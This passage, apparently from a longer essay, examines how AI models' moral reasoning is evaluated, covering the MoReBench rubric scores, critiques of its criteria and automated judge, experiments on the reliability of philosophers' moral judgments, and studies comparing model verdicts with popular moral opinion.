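An answer earns points for doing what a positive criterion describes and for avoiding what a negative one describes. Its score is the points earned divided by the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. In this example, the score is 10 / 13, or 77 out of 100. If the answer had also recommended leaving Alex with Maya, it would have scored 7 / 13, or 54. Because avoiding mistakes earns points, even an empty answer would score about 10 out of 100 on a typical rubric.

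A rubric gives credit only for what its writer anticipated. In this case, nobody has asked Alex to agree to the dangerous climb, and someone confused from lack of oxygen may be unable to consent to it. An answer that raised this would probably impress an ethicist, but it would earn no points for doing so because none of the 20 criteria covers it. Mentioning the researchers' reputations would earn two points.

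### The automated judge

Chiu and colleagues used an automated judge instead of having people mark all the answers. The judge, GPT-oss-120b, is an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It receives an answer and one criterion, and returns yes or no.

To check the judge, two experts marked the same 7,176 combinations of answer and criterion, and one expert's marks were picked at random as the standard. Macro-F1 measured how well the other marks matched this standard, averaging agreement on the yeses and on the noes, with 100 for a perfect match. The judge scored 77 and the other expert 75. GPT-5 scored 78, but cost $156 for these decisions, compared with $2 for the judge.

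So the judge agrees with an expert about as well as a second expert does. That is reassuring about the judge but less so about the criteria, which were supposed to be objective. Chiu and colleagues call the experts' agreement excellent and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement). This is hard to square with a macro-F1 of 75. When two people say yes equally often,

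kappa = 2 × (macro-F1 / 100) − 1,

which gives 0.50 here, a level usually described as moderate. If 0.50 is closer to the truth, even two philosophers will often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion that a third philosopher wrote. Random errors of this kind mostly cancel out over hundreds of cases, but they make the score on any single case unreliable.

### What the models scored

Chiu and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on 500 of the cases. The final answers scored between 63.4 (Claude Sonnet 4) and 77.6 (the larger of two Qwen3 models), with a mean of 72.3. The answers satisfied 85% of the criteria for harmless outcomes but only 65% of those for logical process.

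The paper's main text concentrates on the models' thinking, which averaged only 55.0. That score is a poor guide to a model's quality when the company releases only a summary of the thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 36.1 on its summarized thinking and 74.3 on its answers. People who ask for advice mostly care about the answer, and the answers are also the part to compare with lay ratings.

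Chiu and colleagues conclude that models are better at avoiding harm than at weighing considerations, and that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predict its moral reasoning. Their claim about size holds less well for the models' final answers than for their thinking. Smaller models beat larger ones from the same family in several cases, but, contrary to the paper's text, the larger Claude and Qwen models gave the higher-scoring final answers.

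They also conclude that models are partial to particular moral theories, based on another 150 cases in which they told models which of five theories to apply. The final answers scored highest on Kantian ethics (77.4) and utilitarianism (76.0), and lowest on David Gauthier's contractarianism (68.8), which derives morality from a bargain between self-interested people. These results show that models apply some theories better than others on request, but not which theory a model favors when nobody has named one.

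Length affects all of these scores, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Chiu and colleagues therefore report a second score, which is the original score per 1,000 characters. On this score, Claude Sonnet 4 moves from last place to first, with 30.6, and the larger Qwen3 model falls to 12.9, because Claude's answers were about a third as long. This correction is too harsh, since an answer that grew from 1,000 to 2,000 characters and raised its original score from 50 to 90 would get a lower corrected score. But because the ranking depends so heavily on whether scores are corrected for length, it is weak evidence about which model reasons best.

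### Asking models to write the criteria

Lazar, who co-wrote the more sceptical study with Kilov, disagrees with the pessimistic reading of MoReBench. He and Zhu point out that the philosophers listed what a good answer should contain, while the models had to write an answer. An essay that follows one line of argument will leave out considerations that its author knows about. For a fairer comparison, Zhu and Lazar gave models nearly the same instructions as the philosophers and had them write rubrics for 100 of the cases. The automated judge then checked whether each of the philosophers' criteria had a match in the model's rubric.

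| Model | Philosophers' criteria captured by the model's list | Score of the model's ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |

Both columns weight the criteria by importance. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that models can identify most of the considerations that philosophers think relevant. The result does mean we can't infer from the original scores that GPT-5.4 would miss a consideration if asked for a list, just because it left that consideration out of an answer.

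The higher figures partly reflect the format, because a model writing a list can mention everything without having to reach a decision. The number of criteria matters less than one might expect. In a sample of 100 cases, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case and the philosophers wrote about 23. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote about 23, and its lists still captured far more than its essays did.

A more serious problem is that a list can match a criterion without doing what the criterion requires. One mountain criterion is that the answer explains how its reasoning supports its conclusion. A model matches this criterion by writing that a good answer should justify its conclusion, which requires no reasoning about mountains. Many criteria in the logical-process dimension, and some in the others, have this form. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a rubric shows what a model knows but doesn't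 test whether it can organize that knowledge, as writing an answer does.

The results for small models suggest that the test is too easy. Mistral 7B captured more of the philosophers' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its answers scored 18 points lower. Some criteria fit almost any dilemma. Four of the 20 criteria for the mountain case, with about a fifth of the total weight, require only that the answer consider the implications of both options, reach a clear conclusion, justify it and keep it consistent with the values discussed. Alternatively, a very small model may know nearly everything that philosophers consider relevant. A useful check would be to compare the philosophers' criteria for one case with a model's list for a different case. If the mismatched list still captured 50%, then 86% would be much less impressive.

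Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosopher's. They had chosen cases in which the philosophers' rubrics seemed to have the most unique content, so the ratio of 2.26 probably understates how many more unique points the models' rubrics generally contain.

About 80% of the difference comes from two categories: practical wisdom or framing, and epistemic humility (acknowledging what one doesn't know). These include general advice to connect the reasoning to the conclusion, present both sides and separate facts from assumptions, so the difference is weaker evidence of who noticed more in each case. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models, 917 to 878.

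In one example, a music journalist has to decide whether to write an anniversary article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher's rubric includes the points that another journalist might write the article anyway and that the other band members may be blameless. Only GPT-5.4's includes the points that the journalist is a lifelong fan, which might bias the decision, and that it would be sensible to consult an editor. All four points seem worth making. The philosopher's two are objections to an argument for refusing, while GPT-5.4's would help the journalist decide carefully.

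### Rewriting the philosophers' criteria

Zhu and Lazar also object that many of the criteria are too narrow. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should describe something most good answers would include. One criterion for a case about refusing medication is that the answer notes that the refusal leaves the therapist with an unclear path forward. A good answer could easily discuss the refusal without making that point.

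Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public cases and rewrite those that broke the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the rewrites. The two models changed 44% of the criteria. The therapist criterion became a broader one about how declining medication would affect treatment options and future care. When Zhu and Lazar rescored the answers of 13 models, the mean score rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and each model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

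Some of the original criteria were too demanding. In a case about taking a German shepherd to college, the philosopher's criterion is that the answer "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large dog. One of GPT-5.4's criteria is that the answer considers the dog's welfare and whether campus life suits it. The judge decided that the same answer met GPT-5.4's criterion but not the philosopher's. Across 5,181 pairs of criteria in which a philosopher and a model made much the same point, answers met the philosopher's version 81.4% of the time and the model's 89.4%.

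The 44% figure is less certain because it depends on which model checks the criteria. Of three models compared on a sample of cases, GPT-5.4 was the strictest. Only 23.8% of the philosophers' criteria were rated too narrow by all three. The models still passed model-written criteria much more often than the philosophers' criteria, but they may prefer criteria that sound like their own.

GPT-5.4 also received only part of the philosophers' instructions. Its prompt included the rule that criteria should fit most good answers but omitted the instruction that each be "highly specific to the moral case". A criterion can be specific to a case without being tied to one argument, and a model given only the rule about generality may treat legitimate detail as a fault.

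At least one of the published rewrites asks for almost the opposite of what the philosopher wanted. In a case about someone with alarming symptoms after taking drugs, the philosopher wanted the answer to say that calming techniques will help more if the symptoms come from a panic attack. The rewritten criterion requires the answer to recognize that the cause is uncertain and to weigh the "limited role" of calming techniques against a possible emergency. This may well be better medical advice, but it combines two requirements in one criterion, which MoReBench's instructions forbid.

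The rewritten criteria also became easier than the ones that had passed the check. Zhu and Lazar rescored five models separately on the rewritten and unchanged criteria. The three larger models averaged 87 on the unchanged criteria both before and after, but their average on the rewritten criteria rose from 58.5 to 96.3. If the rewriting had only removed excessive detail, the rewritten criteria should have been about as hard as the unchanged ones. By that rough standard, about three quarters of the gain is a fair correction and the rest comes from making the criteria too easy.

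After the rewriting, the models' scores are almost the same. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scores 89.0, while Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 88.9. The original scores were also close, at 69.7 for Gemma and 73.0 for Claude. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can organize moral considerations very well. But the scores would look the same if the criteria were so general that an answer could meet them just by mentioning the right topics.

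### How would a philosopher's answer score?

Zhu and Lazar concede that, without human answers to the same cases, nobody can tell whether a model that matches 60% of a philosopher's rubric does better or worse than a person would. This applies to both their 89 and the original 72. A philosopher writing an essay on the mountain case might also leave out half of what another philosopher had listed.

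Chiu and colleagues scored some human answers in a small experiment to check the rubrics. Six experts each wrote answers of about 500 words at three levels of quality, for a total of 30 cases. They imitated a middle-school pupil for the low level, a college student for the medium level, and a trained philosopher for the high level. Five other experts wrote high-quality answers that defended the opposite conclusions.

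The high-quality answers scored 0.53 on average, and those arguing for the opposite conclusions scored 0.55. The difference was not statistically significant, which suggests that the rubrics don't strongly favor one conclusion. Every model's final answers scored well above both averages. If all these scores are on the same scale, the models covered more of the philosophers' criteria than philosophers did.

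The scores are probably on the same scale, but the formula printed in the paper runs from −1 to 1, where 0.53 would correspond to about 77 out of 100. The experts also worked under worse conditions. They wrote about 500 words, while the models' answers were probably 50% longer on average, and the first group had to defend conclusions assigned at random. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models reason better than philosophers, though it does make 72 look less like a poor score.

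The low-quality answers scored worse, but according to *Notes on MoReBench*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, the rubrics did not clearly separate medium from high quality. Philosophers' answers scored nearly as well when they imitated a college student as when they wrote as philosophers. The rubrics may therefore miss much of what training in ethics adds to an answer, even though people with that training wrote them.

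Scoring the same human answers again with the rewritten criteria could settle part of the dispute over the rewriting. If the answers imitating a middle-school pupil now scored 85, the rewriting would have removed most of the rubrics' power to detect bad reasoning. If the high-quality answers rose to 90 while the low-quality ones stayed far behind, Zhu and Lazar's optimism would have much better support.

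### Expert criteria and lay approval

Nobody has yet compared rubric scores with lay ratings of the same responses. Chiu and colleagues came closest by comparing the models' scores with their standing on Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public ask questions and choose between two models' answers. They found no clear relationship. For the final answers, the correlations with Chatbot Arena and three tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding ranged from −0.12 to 0.43.

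With only 14 models, these correlations are very imprecise. A correlation of 0.43 has a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.78, so a strong relationship is possible. Chatbot Arena users can ask about anything, so a model might please them with its code while giving poor moral advice, or the reverse.

The models' scores on MoReBench are also consistent with their success among lay raters. A model whose advice scores 72 could still beat Appiah, whose reply might score 55 on the same rubric.

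Suppose researchers collected both measures for the mountain case. Lay raters might choose the short answer above, which tells the leader to turn back, over a long one that also covers the data, the researchers' reputations and Maya's wishes, even though the long answer would score higher on the rubric. This would show that the raters cared about something other than the number of considerations listed, but not that they had missed any. They might have noticed the point about reputations and found it trivial when a climber could die.

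The gap also wouldn't show that ethicists prefer the long answer. An expert who wrote the criteria one at a time might still choose the short answer after reading both, because a good answer leaves some things out. Ethicists disagree with each other about cases, so a rubric that two of them wrote can't represent the whole profession.

To find out why lay raters and the rubric differ, researchers could show raters a consideration that their preferred answer omits and let them choose again. Raters who switch probably overlooked it the first time. Those who keep their choice probably think it matters less than the rubric's author did, which would be a real moral disagreement.

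A small gap between rubric scores and lay ratings would also be hard to interpret. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria and may also impress lay raters, so the two measures could agree largely because of length. Researchers would need to compare answers of similar length and have ethicists and lay raters choose between the same whole answers. They could then test whether the rubric predicts the ethicists' choices better than the lay raters'.

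## How reliable philosophers' own moral judgments are

When ethicists and lay raters disagree about a moral response, the ethicists' scores are the better guide to its moral quality only if ethicists judge moral questions more reliably. Psychologists have found that ordinary people's judgments about hypothetical cases shift with irrelevant details, such as the order of the cases. Some philosophers reply that these findings no more cast doubt on professionals' judgments than lay people's arithmetic mistakes cast doubt on mathematicians. Rini examines this reply, known as the expertise defence, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*. Several experiments have tested it by giving philosophers the same kinds of cases.

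### Two trolley cases in two orders

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of cases such as Switch and Push, and varied which case came first. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a man into its path.

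Reading order affected philosophers' ratings, although it has no bearing on whether the two acts are equally wrong. Of the philosophers who read Push first, 73% gave both acts the same rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first. People who had just condemned pushing the man tended to condemn flipping the switch too, while people who had just approved of flipping the switch still condemned pushing. Order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other two groups.

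The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The doctrine could explain why pushing is worse, since the man's body stops the boxcar. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers who read Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favored the same answer, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Among people with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialization or competence in ethics, the gap was 62% against 29%.

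Schwitzgebel suggests that philosophical skill in such cases is largely the ability to find principles that justify a judgment already made. If he is right, an ethicist could defend a score for a moral response very well even if the score came from something irrelevant. But the effect of case order on which principles philosophers endorse is the least secure finding in this research. In a larger experiment by the same researchers, 59% of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed double effect, almost the same as the 62% who endorsed it after reading Switch second.

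### Specialists in ethics and time to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) describe that larger experiment in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. It had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors who specialized in ethics. Everyone read Switch and one other case, either Push or a variant called Drop, in which a lever drops the man into the boxcar's path.

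The average rating across all participants for flipping the switch was 3.2 when Switch came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). This effect is fairly large, about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The order effects on Push and Drop were smaller. Philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as those of the other academics in all three cases.

The next table shows how many people gave both cases the same rating. The figures for other academics are estimates based on the published totals.

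| Group | Switch first | Switch second | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers specializing in ethics | 26% | 56% | 30 |
| Other philosophers | 42% | 52% | 10 |
| Other academics | about 33% | about 60% | about 27 |

Taken together, the philosophers shifted by about 14 points, roughly half as much as the other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's test of this difference gave a p-value of 0.08, so it could be due to chance, but the philosophers could also have a real advantage. If they do, it is odd that the specialists in ethics don't share it. The ethicists shifted the most of the three groups, though this estimate comes from only 99 people and has a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 48 points.

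Half of the participants were told to reflect. Before answering, they had to wait at least 15 seconds and consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the rest. Reflection changed their answers, with only 39% rating the two cases the same, compared with 54% of the rest, but it didn't detectably reduce the influence of order.

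About three quarters of the philosophers said they were familiar with the trolley problem and with double effect, and 40% said they already had a stable opinion. The order of the cases affected the answers of both groups at least as much as those of other philosophers. An ethicist who scores a series of moral responses could be influenced in the same way without knowing it, so researchers who recruit a panel should give each member the cases in a different order.

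### Lives saved and lives lost

The same participants also answered a well-known puzzle about risk. A disease will kill 800 people if nobody acts. Program A will save 200 of them. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read a version that described the same programs by how many people will die, with 600 dying under program A. A second puzzle, about a nuclear meltdown, had the same structure.

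Philosophers chose the risky program 79% of the time when the options described deaths and 32% of the time when they described lives saved. The other academics chose it 83% and 43% of the time. Philosophers shifted by 47 points and the others by 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The shift might be rational if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", since Program A would then sound better in that version than in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation because the effect should then have been just as strong in the second puzzle each person read, but it was weaker. Many of the philosophers also knew the puzzle and presumably understood that the numbers were exact.

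These results can't show which group judged better. Averaged over the two versions, philosophers chose the risky program about 56% of the time and the other academics about 63%, so which group was right more often depends on which program is the right choice. Perhaps either is acceptable, since both save 200 people on average. The experiment measures only stability. A reliable judge needs stability, but a person with firm and mistaken opinions can have it too.

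### Evidence of a small advantage

Other studies had more mixed results. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when somebody else does it. Philosophers' and non-philosophers' judgments shifted by about the same amount, but in opposite directions. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* found that adding irrelevant options to the Push case made pushing seem more acceptable to both moral philosophers and lay people.

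*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) describes a broader experiment in which moral philosophers and lay people responded to five scenarios, each built around a different bias. In one scenario, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but this will draw the shark toward a fisherman. Participants rated how far they agreed that he should make the noise, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The wording had a significant effect on lay people's answers but not on the philosophers'.

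Across the five scenarios combined, the wording influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but not significantly so. Wiegmann and Horvath's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, the 2020 preprint of the study, reports that philosophers were less biased in two scenarios, the shark and a version of the disease puzzle. In a comment on the 2021 article, Wiegmann conceded that the shark result would no longer be significant after correcting for the testing of five scenarios, but the disease puzzle result would be.

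The surviving result conflicts with that of Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no advantage for philosophers on the same kind of puzzle. The comparison groups may explain some of the conflict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's non-philosophers all had graduate degrees, while Horvath and Wiegmann compared philosophers with lay people. An advantage over lay people could come from years of education in any subject. The source of the advantage hardly matters for deciding whether ethicists are better raters than people recruited online, but it does matter for deciding whether to credit training in ethics.

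A reader of the article objected that the shark result may not involve bias. The word "killed" might suggest that the man intends to kill the fisherman, and intentions may matter morally. Horvath replied that nothing in the scenario suggests such an intention, so lay people who inferred one had misread it, and the philosophers would still have the advantage of understanding the case better. This reply seems right, though understanding a case is a more modest kind of expertise than judging it correctly. Careful readers would also be better at rating moral responses, since raters have to notice what the letter writer said.

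Ethicists seem to have at most a modest advantage in resisting irrelevant influences, and it may not extend to every kind of influence. Lay raters showed the same biases, so none of this favors them. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to rating moral responses, because the experiments asked for quick verdicts on cases that philosophers invented to be hard, whereas a rater has an argument to examine and usually an ordinary problem to think about.

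### Can anyone identify a moral expert?

Watson and Guidry-Grimes introduce the problem of moral expertise with a hospital example. Everyone approves when a physician asks a kidney specialist for help with a patient's kidneys, but many people are scandalized if she asks an ethicist about the moral implications of a treatment plan.

In a 1972 argument quoted by Schuster and Kilov (2025) in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Peter Singer says that moral philosophers are familiar with moral concepts and arguments and have "ample time to gather information and think about it". So he thought we should expect them to reach well-founded conclusions more often than people who lack both the familiarity and the time.

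The experiments on order and framing do little to weaken Singer's argument, because a philosopher who spends 98 seconds on a case hasn't had the ample time it assumes. But most ethicists who rate moral responses haven't had ample time either. The experts on the Wharton panel typically spent only about four minutes on each pair of replies. Singer's argument therefore supports an ethicist's considered essay more than a score the same ethicist gives between other tasks.

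In 2011, David Archard argued against philosophers' claim to moral expertise. On his view, even a well-developed moral theory rests on common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people already know and live by. Philosophers can make these rules more systematic, he argues, but they have no independent source of moral knowledge that would oblige others to defer to them. If Archard is right, an ethicist has no special authority to dismiss a popular moral response merely because it is conventional. But people who write to "The Ethicist" are often stuck because two common-sense rules conflict, and someone with practice in sorting out such conflicts might still help them.

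Schuster and Kilov also raise a problem from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, which is how anyone could recognize a moral expert. If two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can settle the matter, and over time the biopsies show which of them is more reliable. Ethics has no comparable test, so when ethicists and lay raters disagree about a response, we can't consult a record of which group was right in earlier cases. The lack of a test might also keep people from becoming moral experts. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020) point out in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* that people normally develop expertise by adjusting to accurate feedback, and conclude that without such feedback moral expertise is unlikely to reach a high standard.

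Even without knowing the right verdict, we can partly check a judge's reliability by testing whether she contradicts herself, misreads the facts of a case or accepts an invalid argument. The experiments on order and framing are checks of this kind. A judge who often fails them is unreliable, but she may still be wrong about what matters most even if she passes.

### A bad argument for a good decision

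Suppose a woman promised her father never to move him to a care home. He now has advanced dementia, and caring for him is exhausting her. A model advises her to move him on the grounds that he has forgotten the promise and a forgotten promise binds no one.

An ethicist would probably see that this argument fails, since you still owe a friend $500 if he forgets that he lent it to you. The ethicist might also notice that the response leaves out what the father wants now and whether a nurse could come to the house. Moving him may still be the right decision, so two ethicists could agree about both faults and disagree about the care home. A lay rater who thinks moving him is right might give the response full marks.

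The example separates skill in argument, knowledge of the relevant considerations, and the ability to reach correct verdicts. There is some evidence that philosophers are skilled in argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn, in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. They also cite a 2010 study in which philosophers did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple math problems with tempting wrong answers. That result is encouraging if the worry is that raters will be tempted by a model's familiar-sounding answer. But people who are good at such tests may be more likely to study philosophy, so neither result shows that philosophical training produced the skill. In another study they cite, a 40-hour course in logic did not improve undergraduates' performance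 on a standard reasoning task.

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. Most believed that philosophers are better at both analyzing and judging moral problems, but while they widely agreed about analysis, they were more divided about judgment. They were assessing their own profession, so the survey is better evidence of what philosophers believe about their expertise than of whether they have it.

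According to *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* (2021), the dominant view is that philosophers understand moral questions better but are not better judges of what is right. The article argues that this view is inconsistent because, other things being equal, someone who understands a problem better should also judge it better.

This argument is persuasive for some mistakes. A person who decides to move her father only because of the bad argument about forgotten promises may change her mind when she sees that it fails. But other things may not be equal, since a philosopher may be attached to a theory or, as Schwitzgebel suspects, may use her skill in argument to defend her first reaction. Many hard decisions also depend on how much weight each consideration deserves, and someone could know all the considerations in the care-home case and still give the daughter's exhaustion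 too much or too little weight. Better understanding should therefore improve verdicts somewhat, and more when people go wrong by overlooking something.

In rating studies, the question raters are asked therefore matters as much as who the raters are. Ethicists have a stronger claim to be right when they object to a response's reasoning or to an omission than when they object to its recommendation. A single question about which response is better or more useful doesn't separate these objections. It also makes it unclear how to interpret the finding that lay raters saw no advantage in philosophers' responses, since any advantage may have been in the arguments.

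### Why a panel's average is hard to read

Ethicists disagree with each other about cases, principles and the nature of morality. In the 2015 experiment, about 60% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect and about 40% did not. Suppose ethicists rate a model's response that an army may bomb a weapons factory even though this will kill some people living nearby, because their deaths are only a side effect. Those who accept the doctrine might give the response a 6 out of 7, and those who reject the doctrine might give it a 2. With a 60/40 split, the average would be 4.4, the same as a vague response could get if every ethicist found it mediocre.

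The average would also depend heavily on who was on the panel. If researchers drew panels of 11 at random from a profession split 60 to 40 in favor of the doctrine, about four panels in five would include between five and eight supporters. The average score for the bombing response would range from 3.8 to 4.9 across those panels, even though no ethicist had changed their mind. Many published differences between models and people are smaller than that range. Publishing each panelist's score, along with their view of the doctrine, would at least show why they disagreed.

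Relying on one ethicist avoids the inconsistency but hides the disagreement. Schuster and Kilov describe MedEthEx, an early system that learned to give medical ethics advice from one professional's judgments. Because every training case needed one definite answer, the system could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Its advice could only approximate what that professional would have said.

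Pooling ethicists' judgments works well when they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 11 independent ethicists has a 60% chance of picking the better of two responses, the majority will pick it about 75% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority will pick it only about 25% of the time. This follows from the Condorcet jury theorem, which Schuster and Kilov discuss for lay crowds. Without an independent check, nobody knows whether ethicists' accuracy on a controversial case is closer to 60% or 40%. Ethicists who read the same books and had the same teachers are also unlikely to judge independently.

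But people who disagree about theory can still agree about which responses are poor. A defender and a critic of double effect can both see that the argument about the forgotten promise is bad, and neither needs a theory to notice that a response has ignored half of the letter. The reviewers of MoReBench's rubrics relied on this when they removed criteria that assumed contested moral claims. The trolley experiment also offers some support. Participants disagreed about double effect and about whether diverting the boxcar (Switch) was as bad as pushing or dropping a man in front of it, but only 2% rated diverting it as worse.

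This reply is strongest for AI responses with obvious faults. Lay raters often reject those too, so ethicists may agree most in cases where their judgment adds little. When two competent responses recommend different things, ethicists' moral theories are more likely to influence their scores, and a panel may split for reasons that have little to do with how well either response is argued.

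## Tests of whether models reproduce common moral opinion

Appiah suspected that GPT-4 had found a "cultural average". Language models learn from an enormous amount of text, much of it full of moral opinion. When a model advises the man with the trust fund to tell his spouse, it may be responding to the facts in his letter or repeating what people usually write about secrets in a marriage. Both could produce the same advice word for word, so even a unanimous panel of ethicists couldn't tell from one good reply whether Appiah was right. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by comparing models' verdicts with popular opinion across many cases, and by changing the wording of a case to see whether the verdict changes.

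### Delphi and the prediction of popular verdicts

Delphi, an early system that its developers describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), was designed to reproduce common moral opinion. It learned from 1.7 million examples of judgments on everyday situations, drawn from existing datasets on topics including social norms, moral stories and social bias. Paid online workers had supplied the judgments, and the developers used them unchanged.

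A model of this kind learns by matching its probabilities to the workers' answers. Suppose that 70% of workers call it rude to leave a party without saying goodbye, and 30% call it fine. If the model gives "rude" a probability of *p*, the usual training penalty averages

−0.7 ln(*p*) − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* = 0.7. A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce the poll, including anything the majority got wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi paper, makes this objection. Even a very good model of the data, it argues, could only mimic the population that supplied the judgments, and we shouldn't expect it to learn a general sense of ethics.

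The majority's answers may also be inconsistent with each other, which Snoswell and colleagues raise as a problem for using popular judgments as a standard. Suppose three people are deciding whether to tell a friend that his partner is cheating on him. They all think they should tell him if he would want to know and telling him would put nobody in danger, but not otherwise.

| | He would want to know | Telling him is safe | Tell him |
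|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion. A model that predicted the majority's view on every question would give inconsistent answers.

Popular moral verdicts are often right. A model must learn general patterns to predict them for situations not in its data, and some of those patterns may be sound moral principles. The objection is that training rewards the popular answer whether or not it is sound.

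The models behind chatbots learn mostly from ordinary text, but popular opinion may influence them in a similar way. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, note that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word usage in their training data. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) finds that models' judgments of real dilemmas match people's judgments where most people agree. Where people are divided, the models tend to approximate the majority opinion and draw on a narrower set of values than people do. This is roughly what Appiah's explanation predicts, and it matters because people rarely need advice about cases where most people agree.

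The average may also reflect some cultures more than others. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers found models overestimate the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimate those of non-Western ones.

### High correlation and poor agreement

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) discusses a 2023 experiment by Dillion and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 rated 464 scenarios, ranging from yelling at a server to harming another person. Its ratings correlated strongly with people's, at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

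According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues had 940 people rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and compared the average ratings with predictions from GPT-4o and the older text-davinci-003. The correlations were again high, but in 52 of the 60 situations the models' ratings clearly differed from the human averages. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

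An invented example shows how both results can hold. People and two models rate five acts on a scale from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very good).

| Act | People's average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the last slice of cake without asking | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Arriving late for dinner | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Reading on a train | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lending a neighbor a ladder | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
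| Helping a stranger move a sofa | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

Model A's rating is always three times the human average plus one, so its correlation with people is 1. But it matches the human average on only one act, is off by 1.4 points on average, and rates moving a sofa as morally good as an act can be. Model B ranks some acts in a different order than people do, which lowers its correlation to 0.8, but it is off by only 0.4 points on average.

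Correlation ignores any difference that comes from stretching or shifting the whole scale. A measure that doesn't ignore it is the concordance correlation coefficient,

2*s*ₓᵧ / (*s*ₓ² + *s*ᵧ² + (*x̄* − *ȳ*)²),

where *s*ₓᵧ is the covariance of the two sets of ratings, *s*ₓ² and *s*ᵧ² are their variances, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their means. It is 0.5 for Model A and 0.8 for Model B, which puts the two models in a more sensible order.

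Grizzard and colleagues also found that one model gave only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other 16, while the average human ratings had 57 different values. Averaging partly explains this difference, because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere on the scale, whereas one person rating 60 situations would probably also repeat a few numbers. The models also gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different, which is more worrying.

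These two models tracked the popular ranking of actions but didn't reproduce popular ratings. That is a good reason not to use them in place of human participants, as Grizzard and colleagues warn, but it doesn't show that the models judge badly. Someone who thinks eating meat is much worse than most people think it is will also differ from the average, and may be right.

### Rewording the same dilemma

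A verdict that changes when nothing morally relevant has changed is a better sign of shallow judgment. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. The posts dated from early 2025, so the models were less likely to have trained on them. Four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or decline to give a verdict.

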